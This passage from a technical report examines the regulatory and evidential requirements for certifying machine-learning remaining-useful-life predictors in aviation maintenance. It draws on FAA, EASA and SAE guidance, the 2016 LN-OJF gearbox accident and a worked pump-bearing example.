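The cheapest way to collect such evidence is to use the predictions only as advice at first and compare each one with what the inspectors find. *PHM Standards Panel 2012* (Walz, 2012), a set of slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly suggested that companies could first introduce flight-critical systems in a supporting role and promote them later. However, if the inspectors find ten damaged bearings a year, reaching 180 takes 18 years. The inspectors also replace those bearings before they fail, so the comparison tests whether the network detected the damage but not whether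 it predicted the failure time correctly.

Predictions are safest to use when they can only bring maintenance forward. The FAA circular *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives the example of an airline that removes a brake with 5% of its wear allowance left, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2%. An airline that acts on whichever comes first, the prediction or the fixed limit, loses some useful life when the predicted remaining life is too low, and is no worse off than before when it is too high.

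That holds only if people do not relax the fixed checks. Regulators have let helicopter operators install monitoring systems on a "no hazard, no credit" basis, with a statement that the system gives no safety benefit. In comments published by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a maker of monitoring systems objected that the statement was false, since the data can prompt maintenance before a dangerous failure. The objection is fair, but it also shows why the formal category is not enough, because a mechanic who believes the system catches dangerous failures may look less closely during the inspection.

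### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators call the second and third uses *credit*. Walz defines it as approval for a monitoring application that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practice or flight operations. For helicopters, the FAA's guidance is Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), a part of Advisory Circular 29-2C. It covers health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record vibration and flight loads. Walz lists its three basic requirements:

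- qualification of the equipment, both on the aircraft and on the ground
- validation of the credit
- instructions for keeping the system airworthy

Validation has to cover everything from the sensor to the result that someone acts on. For a learned predictor, this would include the input scaling, the network and the alarm threshold, so a low RMSE for the network alone would not be enough. The applicant first assesses how serious a wrong result would be. According to *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, a summary from the German Aerospace Center, the applicant may then comply through a mix of qualification and mitigating actions, such as an independent check.

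The FAA's 2022 circular covers airline maintenance programmes. It is guidance, not law, and several of its conditions matter for a transferred model:

- The operator has to name the fleet, and that fleet needs an FAA-approved monitoring system.
- The operator needs a procedure for analysing the effect of changes to the fleet, and should consider tracking parts that move between monitored and unmonitored aircraft.
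- If data are missing, mechanics may have to go back to the manual task.
- Certain operators have to report faults that the system missed, and alarms that the repair shop could not confirm.
- Monitoring cannot replace a "required inspection item".

If the system replaces an airworthiness limitation, the FAA treats its function as critical by default. EASA requires inspections and a retirement time "or approved equivalent means" for the main structural parts of large helicopters, so a network that replaced the life limit on one of these parts would have to qualify as such a means.

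Airlines and manufacturers set most routine maintenance tasks through a procedure called MSG-3. Rajamani explains in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* that MSG-3 now includes an extra level of analysis to decide whether a monitoring task may replace a conventional one. His example is an engine whose magnetic plugs, which collect metal chips from the oil, need checking every 100 hours. With a sensor that counts debris continuously, the manufacturer might extend the interval to 500 hours. The sensor measures damage that has already begun, so its reliability is easier to prove than that of a network that forecasts a failure thousands of hours ahead.

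MSG-3 accepts monitoring only as a substitute for a conventional task or as part of a hybrid. In 2025, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published ARP7122, *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, partly to allow monitoring with no conventional backup. The document gives designers nine questions to answer, about subjects such as justification, mitigation and continued validation. SAE's description of the document leaves one question to the applicant and the regulator: "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?"

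### Rules written for machine learning

EASA requires more evidence for a tool the more people rely on its output. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is similar to the difference between using a predicted RUL as advice and using it to extend a maintenance interval. An airline planner who consults a predicted RUL before making a decision would probably be using what EASA calls Level 1 AI, which assists a human. Level 2 systems make some decisions themselves under human oversight.

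EASA also wants applicants to state the limits of a system's operational domain, show that their data are representative, and watch for drift after deployment. These requirements address transfer indirectly. Short and long flights are different domains, so an applicant would have to show that a network trained on short flights generalises to long ones. EASA's paper contains no test for a model adapted with unlabelled data, and representative sensor readings do not show that the target machines fail at the same level of wear as the training machines.

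EASA's formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, so a predictor trained on labelled source data and unlabelled target data should fall within its scope. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

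SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025. The target publication date was June 2026, according to slides from the same month (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

Outside aviation, ISO 13381-1 gives general guidelines for forecasting machine faults. It helps engineers agree on terms and plan a prognosis, but it does not provide an acceptance test for a particular model. The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These could include a predictor that stops a press to protect its operator, but would not normally include one that only helps to plan repairs. The regulation does not cover aircraft, where the AI Act applies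 through aviation law.

| Document | Status and date | Transfer to new machines |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, MG 15 | Guidance, February 2003 | Written for helicopter monitoring, with validation of each credit |
| FAA circular 43-218 | Guidance, July 2022, editorial update December 2025 | Indirect: approval by fleet, analysis of changes |
| SAE International, ARP7122 | Recommended practice, May 2025 | No set amount of evidence for any use |
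| EASA, Notice 2025-07 | Proposal, 10 November 2025 | Indirect: operational domain and data |
| EASA, AI Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance, 3 June 2026 | Indirect, as above |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025, publication planned for June 2026 | General standard for machine-learning equipment |
| ISO 13381-1 | Voluntary guideline, first issued in 2004 and since revised | General guidance only |
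| EU AI Act | Law, in force since 1 August 2024, obligations phased in | For aviation, through aviation rules |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Assessment of the safety component, not of transfer as such |

### Systems already in use

*Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, a 2025 review by Meissner, Pohya and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines, found that airlines were adopting condition-based maintenance systems slowly and using them only for non-critical tasks and to avoid unplanned breakdowns. It attributes the slow adoption partly to sparse guidance, since large aeroplanes have no equivalent of the helicopter rules.

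The best-documented credits are for narrower functions than RUL prediction. Rajamani mentions two systems at Delta that monitor structure on Boeing 737s, one for the rear pressure bulkhead and one for the installation of Wi-Fi antennas. Each checks one known location for damage, which engineers can test on sample structures, and neither has to estimate how long another airline's machine will last.

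The 2026 compressor study by Zhang and colleagues was retrospective. The airlines had already removed the units, and nobody had postponed maintenance because of the predictions, so the study does not show what happens when mechanics act on them.

### A gearbox that gave no warning

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus EC 225 LP helicopter, registered LN-OJF, came off in flight near Turøy in Norway. All 13 people on board died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the eight second-stage planet gears of the main gearbox. These gears circle a central gear while turning on their own bearings. The crack began at a tiny pit in a bearing surface, grew beneath the surface and broke the gear.

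The helicopter carried a HUMS that calculated condition indicators from vibration, which engineers compared with thresholds and checked for trends. Because the HUMS was not a learned RUL model, the accident provides no evidence about the accuracy of neural networks, but it does bear on the more basic question of whether the data contained a warning at all.

The operator reviewed the HUMS data daily, and Airbus Helicopters received the same data. After the accident, Airbus examined more than 150 flying hours of records, which did not include the last flight, and found no clear trend or abnormal vibration. The gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average. Data from an earlier period, when the gearbox was in another helicopter, looked much the same.

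The investigators give physical reasons why the HUMS was poorly placed to detect this damage. Only one of the helicopter's 25 accelerometers monitored the two planet-gear stages. A damaged bearing produces weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and the meshing gears are louder. The planet bearings also move around the gearbox as they turn. Elsewhere, the system reduces noise by averaging the signal over many shaft turns, but this does not work for these bearings because their vibration is not synchronized with the shaft.

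The magnetic plugs were meant to be the main defence. Airbus expected a damaged bearing to shed metal, which the plugs would collect, well before the gear broke. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times in the 260 hours after installing the gearbox, the last time about 15 hours before the accident, and found nothing.

The bearing had shed flakes with a total area of 28 mm² before the final break-up. A test after a similar accident in 2009 found that the plugs collected 12% of shed debris, so we would expect them to have collected about 3 mm². Mechanics had to remove the gearbox if they found 50 mm² of debris or a single large flake. At 12%, the bearing would have had to shed about 420 mm² for the plugs to collect 50 mm². The chip warning came about two seconds after the engine torque began to change, when the gearbox was already breaking up.

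A neural network using the same sensors might have found a pattern that the condition indicators missed, but there is no evidence that one existed. Later research at Cranfield University found that sensors inside the gearbox can detect more, although the data were limited and the hardware was unsuited to service. For a failure like this one, better sensors would probably help more than a better model.

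### Evidence that existed outside the sensors

The fixed life limit did not protect the helicopter either. The gearbox had flown 1,340 hours, and its planet gears were allowed 4,400, so by that limit they had 3,060 hours left. After the accident, Airbus and the regulators cut the limit to 1,650 hours and then to 1,100. Only the 1,100-hour limit would have retired the gear before it broke.

Few second-stage planet gears had reached their full allowed life, because inspectors had rejected most of them earlier for dents, corrosion and pitting. These early rejections were some warning of a problem. As far as the investigators could establish, Airbus did not cut open any gears scrapped at overhaul between the 2009 accident and this one, so nobody knows whether they had similar cracks. When Airbus later examined nearly 500 planet gears, it found dents and tiny pits on almost all the second-stage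 ones.

The fleet also used bearings from two manufacturers. They were made to the same specification, but one manufacturer's design put 16% to 28% more contact stress on the outer bearing surface, depending on whose calculation is used. Both gears that broke, in 2009 and 2016, had bearings from that manufacturer. Feature alignment could hide this kind of difference.

The return to service also raised a transfer problem. Airbus estimated that, with the new precautions, an undetected fatigue failure of a planet gear would occur about 4.3 times in a billion flight hours. The estimate included service experience from an older model, the AS 332 L1, which has nine planet gears instead of eight. On that model, damage tends to appear first on the inner bearing surface, where it gives an early warning. Accident Investigation Board Norway objected to pooling the data, and calculated that the rate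 without the older model would be 28 in a billion, about 6.5 times Airbus's estimate. Its concern, that evidence from one machine may not apply to another that fails differently, also applies to neural networks, although none was involved here.

### An argument for a transferred model

Suppose an operator wants to inspect its pump bearings every 500 hours instead of every 100. The operator has a network that another company trained on its own failed pumps, and has adapted it with unlabelled data from the pumps in service. To justify the change, the operator needs more than one kind of evidence, because it has to rule out each way a wrong prediction could lead to a failure.

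| Element | Failure it covers |
|---|---|
| Defined operating range | A pump runs at a load, or has a part or sensor, that the evidence does not cover |
| Tests on whole units | The network has memorised its training pumps, or their lifetimes have leaked into the test |
| Target failures or teardown inspections | The operator's pumps wear faster, or fail at less wear, than the source pumps |
| Conservative lower bound | The network makes an ordinary error on a pump of the tested kind |
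| Monitoring in service | The pumps, their duty or the software changes after approval |
| Fallback to fixed intervals | Data stop arriving, or one of the other elements no longer holds |

The *operating range* should list the bearing manufacturer and the removal limit as well as speed, load and temperature. The gearbox accident shows why the manufacturer matters, and the compressor example shows why the removal limit does. Software can check speed, load and temperature automatically, using the detectors of unfamiliar readings described earlier. Information about parts and removal limits has to come from maintenance records, so it is important to track parts that move between fleets.

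*Tests on whole units* should use the final network. Each adaptation changes the weights, so a good result for the source model does not establish that the adapted model predicts well. The trial on older fleets described earlier for choosing settings can also test the adaptation procedure, but it shows only whether the procedure worked on those fleets, not whether it worked on these pumps.

### What a teardown can settle

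Evidence from the target pumps is the hardest to replace, because unlabelled readings cannot show whether those pumps fail at a different limit. If some pumps have already failed, the operator should reserve their data for testing the predictions. Otherwise, it can measure wear directly by taking pumps apart when mechanics remove them.

Suppose the network's prediction implies that a bearing has used 40% of its wear allowance after 2,000 hours. If the allowance is 0.5 mm, mechanics should find about 0.2 mm of wear. If they find 0.3 mm, the bearing has worn 50% faster than predicted. At that rate, the remaining 0.2 mm will last about 1,330 hours, while the network predicts 3,000.

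A teardown of this kind checks the link between readings and wear, and the average wear rate, but not whether the bearing survives to 0.5 mm. That figure needs separate evidence, such as rig tests that run a few bearings of the same make to failure. The teardown sample should include some pumps chosen at random, because the results would be misleading if mechanics only opened pumps that already looked worn.

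The measurement may also not detect a crack. The planet gear in LN-OJF broke from a crack beneath the surface, which a mechanic measuring only surface wear would have missed. At least some of the removed parts therefore need to be cut open. The investigators did not call for this, but they recommended that manufacturers examine rejected critical parts until they understand the full nature of any damage.

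### From a lower bound to an inspection date

With enough failed target units, engineers can calculate a lower bound on RUL as described in the previous section. The operator then needs a rule that turns the bound into action. A simple one is

$$\text{next inspection in} = \min(500,\ L)\ \text{hours}$$

where $L$ is the lower bound, and mechanics inspect at once if $L$ falls below 100. If the network predicts 900 hours and the margin is 500, then $L = 400$ and the next inspection comes within 400 hours. The cap of 500 remains even if the network predicts 5,000 hours, which limits the damage that one large overestimate can do.

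The bound should come from target units, since a margin calculated from source pumps covers only errors on those pumps. If the operator has too few target failures for a statistical bound, it can use the shortest life consistent with the physical evidence, though this may leave little room to extend the interval.

### Watching the model in service

If mechanics replace every bearing when the lower bound on its predicted remaining life runs out, the operator cannot observe how long those bearings would have lasted, and may see no failures for years without knowing whether the bound is right. Measuring wear at removal gives the operator something to compare with the prediction.

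If the bound should hold for 95% of bearings, we would expect about one of 20 removed bearings to show more wear than the bound allowed for. If the bound is right and the bearings are independent, the chance of four or more doing so is only 1.6%, so finding that many would be a good reason to stop using the extended interval. Since even one dangerous miss may be too many, the operator should also investigate each one as it happens, and look for other pumps with the same make of bearing or the same duty.

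New software, replaced sensors and changes in duty need review before they cause missed failures. If a pump moves from a site that runs it eight hours a day to one that runs it continuously at a higher load, its wear rate may change while its readings stay within the approved range. A change-impact analysis, like the one the FAA asks airlines for, should determine whether evidence from earlier teardowns still applies.

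### Going back to the fixed schedule

Meissner and colleagues stress that operators need conventional maintenance tasks to fall back on, partly because they must be free to opt out of a monitoring system. The switch back to these tasks needs planning. For example, if the conventional schedule requires a pump inspection every 100 hours and the monitoring data stop 350 hours after the last one, the inspection is already 250 hours overdue. Mechanics have to inspect the pump at once, because waiting another 100 hours would leave it uninspected for 450 hours.

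A predictor fault can also affect the whole fleet at once. If a software update breaks the predictor for 40 pumps, most of them may be overdue on the same day. The operator needs enough mechanics and spare pumps to deal with this, or a shorter maximum interval. Otherwise, it will be tempted to keep using the broken predictor.

The fallback works only as well as the inspections it restores. In the pump example, inspections always find damage in the last 200 hours before failure. The 50-hour plug checks on LN-OJF were not that reliable, and going back to them would not have saved the helicopter. It seems fair to hold a predictor to the standard of the task it replaces, as Rajamani suggests, but someone must have measured how well that task works. The investigators found no certification documents that gave the probability of detection for the helicopter's chip detectors.

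Even a good predictor may be the wrong remedy for a part whose failure alone can bring down the aircraft. The investigators concluded that the integrity of such a part should not depend on chip detection, and recommended that EASA require gearbox designs in which no internal failure is catastrophic. Walz makes a similar point about aircraft in general, noting that a safe design seldom relies on one principle alone and that failure warning is only one of them. For a part with no backup, the operator would need thousands of failures to show that a network could safely replace the life limit, but the fleet would be grounded long before it produced that many.
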